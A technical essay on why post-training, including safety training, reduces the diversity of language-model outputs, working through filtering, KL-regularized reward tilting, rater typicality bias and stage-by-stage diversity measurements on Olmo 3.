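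For gender, by contrast, the majority answer nearly disappeared. About 80% of the base model's customers were men, while the chat model invented almost only women. Nationality changed in a similar way. The base model's three most common choices were American, British and German. The chat model kept American, dropped the other two, and added Chinese and a few Mexican customers. These figures come from a single prompt, and Mohammadi warns that small changes in wording can shift such preferences considerably. Still, a process that removed only rare outputs could not produce these changes.

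The entropy figures show that the chat model's probability is less evenly spread among its five most likely tokens. They leave out all other tokens, so they don't help locate the loss.

Stories provide clearer evidence. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines 20,000 stories generated by four current models from five prompts. Eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between the models. They included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and words for lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. The models seem to have converged on material that was once improbable.

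Stories of this kind are rare even in the post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno found that many of the others contain copyrighted characters or adult content. Safety training could play a part, because discouraging adult content could favour inoffensive stories, such as those about a lighthouse keeper. If so, safety training would have selected stories by their content and made an uncommon kind more likely.

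*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that frontier models overuse rare n-grams in conversation, compared with paraphrases of what they wrote. The effect was smaller in essays and differed between models. Wang mentions "tapestry", "crystallize" and "delve" as words that make writers suspect a machine, and none of them is especially common. A model that uses "tapestry" in every essay is repetitive, but it is not choosing the most probable words. The comparison with paraphrases is evidence against a general preference for common wording, but it cannot identify which stage of training is responsible because it does not show what the base models would have written.

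Much of the lost variety is in responses to harmless requests. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern's website, attributes the loss to preference learning and gives two examples: models that steer every poem towards rhyme, and models that cannot produce random numbers. If someone asks for a random number between 1 and 100, an ideal distribution gives every number the same probability, so it has no tail of unusual answers to remove.

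Losses of this kind are consistent with the single-mechanism claim, because a process that suppressed improbable text everywhere would also cause some of them. But safety training could cause them only if its effects spread from the prompts where it had dangerous outputs to remove. Helpfulness training could cause them directly, because it works on ordinary requests.

### Fewer permitted answers can mean more variety

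Removing dangerous answers, even when it succeeds, need not reduce variety among the rest. Suppose a base model, asked how to get rid of a wasps' nest, recommends burning it with petrol 60% of the time. It gives each of four safer suggestions 10% of the time: call a pest controller, use an insecticide powder, spray the nest at night, or wait until winter. The effective number of answers, measured by entropy, is about 3.4.

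If training removes the petrol and keeps the other suggestions in the same proportions, each safe suggestion rises to 25% and the effective number is 4. The permitted region has shrunk, as Varshney and Varshney's argument requires, but the output has become more diverse because one dangerous answer no longer accounts for so much of it.

Removal can also reduce diversity. If the common answer had been safe and the four rare ones dangerous, only one answer would remain. The effect depends on how the dangerous answers were distributed before removal, so the size of the permitted region does not determine it.

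### Four versions of the claim

"Safety reduces variety" can refer to four different relationships, and they have different consequences for a developer who wants both.

In the strict version of the argument, safety training removes dangerous outputs by suppressing improbable text, so it removes unusual outputs too. This is the only version in which making a model safer necessarily makes its outputs less varied.

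More reliable refusals and less varied answers can have a common cause without one causing the other. If a developer sets a very low penalty for moving away from the reference model, training can move the model far from it. This makes refusals more reliable and also lets the model settle on a few high-scoring answers to ordinary requests.

Safety training may also reduce variety when the reward model misclassifies harmless text as dangerous. If it penalizes murder mysteries as though they were plans for murder, they will become rarer or blander. This is a real drawback of safety training, though a more accurate reward model would reduce it.

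Finally, the loss of dangerous outputs and the loss of unusual ones may occur together without either causing the other. Developers usually teach refusals alongside a uniform chat style, and the style could account for all of the lost variety.

Two experiments could help tell these apart. One leaves out only the safety training, and the other keeps it but restores variety on harmless prompts.

| Version | If developers leave out safety training | If developers restore variety |
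|---|---|---|
| Same process | Variety returns | Dangerous outputs return too |
| Common cause | Variety stays low while the shared cause remains | Safety falls if they do it by weakening the shared cause, but other methods need not affect it |
| Misclassification | Some variety returns, mostly near sensitive topics | Safety holds if they correct only the mistakes |
| Mere co-occurrence | Variety stays low | Safety holds |

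More than one version of the argument can be true of the same model. Misclassifying harmless text as dangerous could be making its crime fiction bland, while an unrelated chat style makes all its poems rhyme. An average over every kind of prompt would combine the two effects, so which kinds of prompt regain variety is as informative as how much variety returns.

To test whether refusals and low variety share a cause, developers would have to change the suspected cause by itself. Leaving out safety training cannot answer the question, because variety stays low whether they share a cause or merely occur together. If the penalty causes both, raising it should make refusals less reliable and ordinary answers more varied. If a uniform chat style causes the low variety but not the refusals, training on more varied example answers should restore variety without changing refusals.

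Both experiments are easily confounded. Deleting the safety data also shortens training, and a model with less training may keep more variety for that reason alone. Ordinary examples of similar length and style would have to replace the deleted ones.

The method of restoring variety matters even more. Suppose a tuned model declines a dangerous request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. If a developer restores variety by raising the temperature from 1 to 2, and the answer again comes down to a single choice, compliance rises to about 9%. A higher temperature makes every improbable choice more likely, so the result would be the same whichever version was true. The rise is therefore not evidence that one process removed both variety and danger.

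## What filtering and reward do to a probability distribution

If a developer could remove every dangerous answer and change nothing else, the effect on the remaining answers would be simple to calculate. Rewarding some answers slightly more than others has a very different effect, which is almost as easy to calculate.

For example, a reference model might give only five answers to a prompt. A and B are ordinary and safe, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30. C and D are unusual and safe, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.15 combined. E is dangerous and has the remaining 0.05.

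### Filtering

Let $s(y)$ be 1 if an answer passes a safety test and 0 if it fails. *Filtering* sets the probability of every failing answer to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$p_*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, s(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, s(y)$$

The prompt is fixed, so the formulas leave it out. The safe share, $Z$, is the probability that the reference model gives a safe answer, which is 0.95 here. Dividing by 0.95 raises the probability of A to 0.526, B to 0.316, C to 0.105 and D to 0.053, so the share of unusual safe answers rises from 0.150 to 0.158.

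Because filtering divides every safe answer's probability by the same number, the ratio between any two safe answers stays the same:

$$\frac{p_*(y_1)}{p_*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences about where people first grew potatoes. If a model is 100 times more likely to name South America than Africa, and both sentences pass the test, that ratio stays the same after filtering.

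A program can sample exactly from the filtered distribution by drawing answers from the reference model until one passes the filter. This takes $1/Z$ draws on average, which is about 1.05 in the example and 5 for a prompt that the reference model answers safely 20% of the time.

Many other distributions also avoid E, including one that always gives A. The filtered distribution is the one closest to the reference in KL divergence. To see why, let $q$ be any distribution that contains only safe answers. For those answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = Z\,p_*(y)$, so

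$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y q(y) \log\frac{q(y)}{Z\,p_*(y)} = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_*) - \log Z$$

The term $-\log Z$ is the same for every $q$. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution. The filtered distribution therefore has a KL divergence of exactly $-\log Z$ from the original distribution, and every other completely safe distribution has a larger one.

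In the example, the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.051. Always answering A raises it to 0.693, and the extra 0.642 comes from losing variety among safe answers, which was unnecessary for safety. Filtering produces a larger divergence when more of the reference model's answers are dangerous. If the reference model explains how to make a weapon 80% of the time, the divergence is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, but the ratios among its safe answers still do not change.

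The effective number of answers falls from 3.4 to 3.0 because E is gone. Among the safe answers alone, it stays at 3.0.

### The optimum of the regularized objective

Preference tuning uses a reward in place of a yes-or-no test. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the distribution that maximizes its objective, a result that several earlier papers also use. The first step is to write the reward and the KL penalty as one average:

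$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y) - \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)\Big]$$

The product in the last bracket is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z_\beta$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z_\beta$$

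The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best possible model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled, an operation called *reward tilting*.

Suppose the safety test stays in place, but A also receives a reward of 0.1 and the other safe answers receive none, perhaps because raters like A's familiar phrasing. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor for A is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

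| | Reference | Filtered | Filtered, with 0.1 extra for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.891 |
| B (ordinary) | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.072 |
| C (unusual) | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| D (unusual) | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.012 |
| E (dangerous) | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of unusual safe answers | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.036 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The small reward reduces the unusual share from 0.158 to 0.036. Raters with a preference this slight would pick A in only 52.5% of comparisons, but the optimal model produces A 89% of the time.

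Because of the penalty, always answering A is still not optimal. It scores 0.065 on the objective, compared with 0.071 for the tilted distribution and 0.050 for the filtered distribution. A smaller $\beta$ would move the optimum closer to always answering A.

A test of safety alone does not favour typical answers, but even a slight preference among the safe answers can. B, though ordinary, loses the same fraction of its probability as C and D, because the reward favours only A and does not depend on how common the other answers are. If the 0.1 went to D instead of A, the share of unusual answers would rise to 0.370.

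### Equal and unequal rewards

When GX-Chen and colleagues compare two answers under the optimum, $Z_\beta$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A test that gives every safe answer the same reward therefore does not favour the common ones, but it also cannot bring back variety. If supervised fine-tuning has already made one answer 1,000 times more likely than an equally good one, it remains 1,000 times more likely.

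If the rewards differ by $\Delta r$, the ratio is multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty weight Bai and colleagues used, a reward difference of 0.1 gives a factor of about $10^{43}$. Training stops long before the ratio changes that much, but the objective keeps pushing it in that direction.

A higher reward can also make up for a low starting probability. Two answers end up equally likely when

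$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\big]$$

In the example, D would need a reward 0.115 higher than A's to become as likely as A. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with two groups of good answers, a more familiar group with a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one with a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the preference would switch to the less familiar group when $\beta$ fell below about 0.13, and the simulated optimum favoured the familiar group at 0.15 and the less familiar one at 0.10. A low $\beta$ therefore favours the answer with the highest reward, which may be an unusual one.

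### Safety as a reward

Filtering is a limiting case of tilting. If safe answers receive a reward of 1 and dangerous ones 0, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove. At any larger $\beta$, some danger remains. From the formulas that Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives for rewards of this kind, the remaining dangerous share is

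$$\frac{1-Z}{(1-Z) + Z\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

For the five-answer prompt, the share of unsafe answers is 1.9% at a $\beta$ of 1 and 0.04% at 0.2. The same $\beta$ gives different levels of safety on different prompts. Making 99.9% of answers safe requires a $\beta$ of about 0.25 for the five-answer prompt, but about 0.12 for the weapon prompt, where the reference model is safe only 20% of the time.

In the common-cause version of the argument, a low $\beta$ produces both reliable refusals and low variety. If the rewards of two safe answers differ by 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.5 when $\beta$ is 0.25 and by 2.3 when it is 0.12, so a lower $\beta$ shifts more probability to the answer with the higher reward.

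However, training can remove dangerous answers without making the safe ones less varied. Making the safety reward ten times larger removes dangerous answers as effectively as making $\beta$ ten times smaller, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of safe answers. The effect on variety depends on how large the safety reward is compared with the reward differences among safe answers.

### Where training departs from the ideal

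These results assume a perfect test, a fully optimized model and a separate distribution for each prompt.

A filter's effect on variety depends on the accuracy of its test. If the test rejects D by mistake, the unusual share falls to 0.111 instead of rising to 0.158. If it passes E by mistake, the distribution does not change at all. A test that wrongly rejected all safe answers at the same rate would leave their ratios roughly intact, so variety is at risk mainly when the test wrongly rejects unusual answers more often than ordinary ones. Whether real tests do this is an empirical question.

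Graded safety scores can reduce variety among safe answers even when the classifier correctly separates them from dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier scores the ordinary answers A and B at 0.99, the unusual but safe answers C and D at 0.94, and the dangerous answer E at 0.10. If training uses the score itself as the reward with a $\beta$ of 0.05, the gap of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of ordinary to unusual answers by $e$, and the unusual share falls to 0.065. Converting the score to pass or fail avoids this, as ReSI does for harmful prompts.

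The optimum also assumes that the reward of every answer is known, but training uses rewards only for the answers that are sampled. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse a setting in which a correct answer counts as correct only if it appears in the sample. Answers that are already more probable are then more likely to gain probability. In a sample of sixteen answers to the five-answer prompt, D would be missing 44% of the time and A almost never. If training treats a missing D as a failure, D loses almost all of its probability even though it is safe.

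Gai and colleagues also describe a "reinforcement bias," in which likelier correct answers gain more probability even when training has access to every correct answer. This is true in absolute terms, as filtering adds 0.026 to A and only 0.003 to D. But both grow by 5.3%, so this second effect does not change their ratio.

Repeated updates can make chance differences grow. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, study reinforcement learning that samples groups of answers and has no KL penalty. If two answers are both correct, the expected change in the log of their ratio after one update is

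$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} K\, \big[\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of samples, $\eta$ the size of the update, and $A^{+}$ the amount by which a correct answer's reward exceeds the group's average, after scaling. The more likely answer appears in the samples more often, so training reinforces it more often and the gap widens. An answer with a probability far below $1/K$ rarely appears and has little chance of recovering. In a small simulation, the model collapsed onto a random correct answer even when all the correct answers started equally likely.

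This drift happens only when some answers in the group fail. If all the answers are safe, they all get the same reward, none is above the group's average, and $A^{+}$ is zero. This kind of algorithm therefore learns nothing from a pass-or-fail safety test on a prompt where the model is always safe. If variety falls on such prompts, the cause must be another part of the reward or the effect of training on other prompts.

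Training on one prompt can change the answers to another because the same network parameters produce both. An update that makes a refusal more likely for a dangerous request may also make it more likely for a harmless request with similar wording. The formulas leave this out because in them each prompt's distribution can change independently.

Exact filtering is also hard when a model writes one token at a time. Kim and colleagues consider a filter that rejects any text containing the word "malaria". An exact filter makes openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, because they often lead to the forbidden word. A program that only blocks the word leaves the opening as common as before and forces a different ending.

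Suppose half of a model's answers open with mosquitoes, and 90% of those go on to mention malaria. Mosquito answers without malaria are then one-tenth as common as answers with another opening. Filtering out answers that mention malaria preserves that ratio, while blocking the word "malaria" during generation makes the two kinds equally common. Blocking makes a rare kind of answer more common in this case, so departures from exact filtering don't always favour typical answers.

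Training on filtered examples never reduces the probability of a token to exactly zero, so a forbidden answer always remains possible. Kim and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science (P ≠ NP), there are models and quickly checkable tests for which no efficient token-by-token model matches the filtered distribution exactly.

### The dispute over reverse KL

Since $J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, maximizing it is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the trained model to the tilted distribution. Textbooks call reverse KL *mode-seeking* because, if the target has two peaks and the model can represent only one, the model that minimizes it tends to fit one peak and miss the other. Forward KL is *mass-covering* because minimizing it spreads the model over both peaks and the gap between them.

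Many researchers blame this property for lost diversity. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that a range of current methods are prone to collapse because they minimize reverse KL. According to Kruszewski and colleagues, the filtered distribution is a sound target, and diversity is lost because of the divergence used to approximate it with a model that cannot match it exactly.

They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The target was always the filtered distribution, and only the divergence varied, from close to forward KL to close to reverse KL. The model trained nearest forward KL was the most likely to find at least one valid proof in 256 attempts. Those trained nearest reverse KL did best on the first attempt, about as well as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On one problem, a model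 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same proof sixteen times.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the usual one-peak explanation because it depends on a model that is too simple to match its target. Minimizing either divergence leads a sufficiently flexible model to the target. They therefore examine the target itself and find that it often isn't diverse. With a small $\beta$ and unequal rewards, the target concentrates on the best-scoring answers. With equal rewards, it keeps any large imbalance already in the reference model.

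They also show that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does not turn training into the minimization of a forward KL divergence to some fixed target. It leads to a different optimum:

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities again stays the same. With the filtered five-answer distribution as the reference, the same 0.1 reward for A and a $\beta$ of 0.05, unusual answers have a 6.0% share under the forward penalty and 3.6% under the reverse penalty. The reward causes most of the reduction in both cases. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, unusual answers keep 0.16% under the forward penalty and almost none under the reverse penalty. The direction of the penalty therefore matters for very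 rare answers, but neither result is diverse.

The two groups are partly discussing different changes. GX-Chen and colleagues change the penalty that ties the model to its reference, which also changes the target. Kruszewski and colleagues keep the target fixed and change which divergence between the model and the target is minimized, so evidence that the first change has little effect isn't evidence against the second.

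The Lean experiment shows that the choice of divergence can matter even when the target stays the same, but Kruszewski and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether this is because the divergences have different optima within the model's limits or merely because they lead training along different paths. Most of their ordinary reinforcement learning runs also had no KL penalty, so every distribution over correct proofs scored equally well, including one that always repeats a single proof. Adding a strong penalty helped preserve diversity.

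GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the target is not the whole explanation either. They trained a language model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. The target keeps the original ratio between the two numbers, but with the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number. Most, but not all, of these settled on 1, which the original model favoured. A target that preserves the ratio cannot explain a switch to 2.

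Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean study, reproduced the collapse in a model small enough for exact calculation. There were 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and the nine whose first and last tokens matched were valid. Each token depended only on the one before it, so the model could not directly match the last token to the first. It could most easily produce a valid sequence by repeating one token. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the three sequences that do this had 97% of the probability, and at 0.1 a single sequence had 97%. The filtered distribution gives about half its probability to the other six valid sequences, which this model had almost stopped producing.

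Dymetman attributes this result to reverse KL, but one of the tests suggests another cause. When the model was conditioned on both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered distribution exactly, training at a small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. The path of training was therefore enough to cause a collapse, even though the model could represent a diverse target. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a third cause, random variation that builds up in the target over long training regardless of the algorithm.

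In the final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues say that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and which divergence training minimizes, so both could contribute to the loss of variety. How much each matters probably depends on the reward. Ordinary preference tuning gives different scores to different safe answers, so its target is narrow when $\beta$ is small, which is enough to explain the loss of variety without mode-seeking. With a pass-or-fail reward, the target can be diverse, so the divergence and the path of training would have to explain more of the loss.

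Optimising for forward KL can also leave a model that often fails the test. In Dymetman's miniature model, the best version by forward KL produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely more than the 35% of the model it started from, while the collapsed version did so almost every time. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that looser adherence to a test does little harm in theorem proving but could be more worrying when the test enforces rules on a model's behaviour.

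## Causes of lost diversity that involve no safety aim

In November 2022, a pseudonymous writer, janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The post described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, kept returning to the same few answers. When janus asked it for a random number, for example, it strongly favoured 97. Janus attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning instead, on answers that people had written and on model-written answers that raters had given the highest score.

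Janus corrected the post. The mistake was easy to make because outsiders could see the model's answers but not how OpenAI had trained it. The correction means that a model can produce very repetitive output after supervised fine-tuning on well-rated answers, without any reinforcement learning.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF on a summarization task reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and between summaries of different texts. The raters only had to pick the better summary, so preference tuning can reduce diversity even when nobody is trying to make the model safer.

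### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, and all three told the same one. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), they attribute this kind of repetition to preference data, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed algorithms. They argue that human raters tend to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. They call this tendency *typicality bias* and connect it to established findings in cognitive psychology.

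The researchers estimated raters' bias toward typical answers using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people had scored for correctness and other qualities. They compared equally correct answers and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each one was. The test covered 6,874 pairs, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Analytics Vidhya, a data science site, reports that raters preferred the more typical answer about 17% to 19% more often.

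That figure is ambiguous. Typical answers won about 54% of the time if it compares their wins with the other answers' wins, about 59% if it compares them with an even split, and about 68% if it means percentage points above an even split. None of these rates supports The Decoder's statement that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer. The answers were also matched only on correctness, so some of the preference may be for clear, well-organized writing, to which base models also tend to assign high probability.

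Zhang and colleagues model the bias as an extra term in the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the extra term is a penalty that grows as an answer becomes less likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of preference tuning gives

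$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The bias raises the reference distribution to a power above one. The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, and the probabilities of the fruit answers change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%.

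Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gave the same figures. A temperature of 2 would undo the change for one-word answers but not for longer ones, because temperature acts on one token at a time while the bias acts on the probability of the whole answer.

Typicality bias reduces the rarest answers most. In the five-answer example, raising the probabilities of the four safe answers to a power of 2 and rescaling them cuts B's probability by about a fifth, C's by nearly three quarters and D's by almost seven eighths. The combined share of the unusual answers, C and D, falls from 15.8% to 3.5%. A reward for A alone, by contrast, reduced B, C and D by the same proportion.

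A slight preference among raters is enough for a large effect. If raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers with probability $p$, an accurate reward model gives it an advantage of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimum multiplies the ratio between the two answers by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a 54% preference multiplies the ratio by 5, a 59% preference by about 38, and a 68% preference by about 1,900. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

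The bias also changes how good an unusual answer has to be. For an unlikely answer $y_2$ to become as probable as a likely one $y_1$, it needs

$$r_{\text{true}}(y_2) - r_{\text{true}}(y_1) = (\alpha+\beta)\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\big]$$

This requirement would shrink towards zero as $\beta$ does if there were no bias, but the bias keeps it at or above $\alpha$ times the difference in log probability.

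Zhang and colleagues point out that a better reward model would not help, because a perfect model of biased raters reproduces their bias. More data from the same raters would not help either, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as preference datasets grow. DPO is affected equally because it fits the same comparisons and has the same optimum.

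Typicality bias penalizes text for being improbable, as the single-mechanism claim requires. But it strengthens whichever response is already common, as lowering the temperature does, so it doesn't favour safe responses. The common response might be explaining how to make a weapon or, after earlier training, refusing to.

Raters' preference for familiar prose can't be the only cause of lost diversity. Diversity also falls during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which doesn't use comparisons between responses, and during training where the reward comes from a program that only checks arithmetic.

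### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on where diversity disappears. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three successive stages of Think (which reasons in writing before it answers), three of Instruct (which answers directly), and six RL-Zero models (trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model).

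The table shows their results for six tasks and the average for all 15. Each change is a percentage of the base model's diversity, measured as distance in meaning.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: kept at the end | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Instruct: kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| Conversations about values | −75 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
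| Questions that invite misconceptions | −66 | 21 | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | 33 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −73 | 28 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23 |
| Average of all 15 | −62 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Think lost most of its diversity during SFT. The SFT examples were about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT pushes a model towards the distribution of its example answers, so similar examples produce a model that gives similar answers. Later stages had little effect, as DPO removed another 4% and reinforcement learning restored 4%.

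Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of a larger fall and a partial recovery. Its SFT stage started from Think after SFT, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. This second round of SFT used examples from a wider range of sources and raised average diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. On the questions that invite misconceptions, diversity rose from 34% to 93%.

Diversity rose sharply in the second round even though that round contains most of the Instruct recipe's safety data. The safety examples may still have reduced diversity, with the broader range of ordinary examples more than making up for the loss.

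So SFT does not always narrow a model. The experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* support the same conclusion. Some models start out more varied than the data they are meant to match and others less varied, and fine-tuning can bring both kinds closer to the data.

DPO reduced diversity by 23% in Instruct but only 4% in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much diversity remained after the earlier training stage. If a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it usually writes, so training on the difference changes little. They did not test this explanation separately. The DPO data also differed somewhat, as the Instruct version added multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

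Each stage's effect on diversity varies by task, which the averages don't show. For stories and conversations about values, where people most want variety, SFT caused most of the loss in both recipes. For news summaries, Instruct lost most at DPO. In school mathematics, DPO made Instruct's answers more varied, but reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Raters' taste can't explain this loss, because the mathematics reward depends only on a check of the final result. The loss fits the drift described earlier, in which training keeps reinforcing whichever correct solution the model happens to sample most.

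Think and Instruct were trained on different data but kept similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%, so broader examples delayed the loss but did not prevent it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when diversity falls and how sharply, but that raising the final level probably requires a different training objective.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety on average, but in most respects they also changed much less than Instruct and Think. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept their variety partly because training changed them little. The loss depended on the reward. The model trained on checks of formatting and other instructions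 kept 99%, and the one trained on passing code tests kept 88%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning makes Think's answers less varied, by making the model skip it. They report that this recovered no diversity, which is fair for most tasks, but their figures show a clear rise on summaries. The distance between summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may be largely mistakes.

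Karouzos and colleagues never varied the safety data while holding the rest fixed, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. That effect could also be indirect. The example answers used to train Olmo 3 came from other companies' models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had already been tuned. If safety training made those models less varied, Olmo 3 could have learned to be less varied from their answers to ordinary prompts.

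### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some of the lost variety consisted only of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues' two distances, $D_a$ between all answers and $D_c$ between correct ones, give an estimate of how much. The share of the loss that is real narrowing among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the distance between all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think, a drop of 0.202. The distance between correct programs fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132. The second drop is about 65% of the first, so about that share of the lost diversity was not due to Think giving fewer wrong answers.

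Karouzos and colleagues state a much lower share for MBPP, 38%. Their stated shares are also lower than those that follow from their figures for the finished Think and Instruct models on most other tasks:

| Task | Real narrowing, as stated | Real narrowing, from the finished models' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
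| Short programming exercises (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The order of the tasks is the same in both columns. On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was among failed programs, while on IFEval nearly all of it was among answers that met the instructions. For MBPP, most of the loss was real according to one column but not the other. The average structural distance between working programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct, which favours the higher figure.

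These shares are approximate because $D_c$ leaves out prompts that a model rarely answers correctly, so the base and tuned figures cover somewhat different questions.

The remaining variety in correct answers is useful. On school mathematics, taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, and its sixteen answers were so alike that voting added almost no information.

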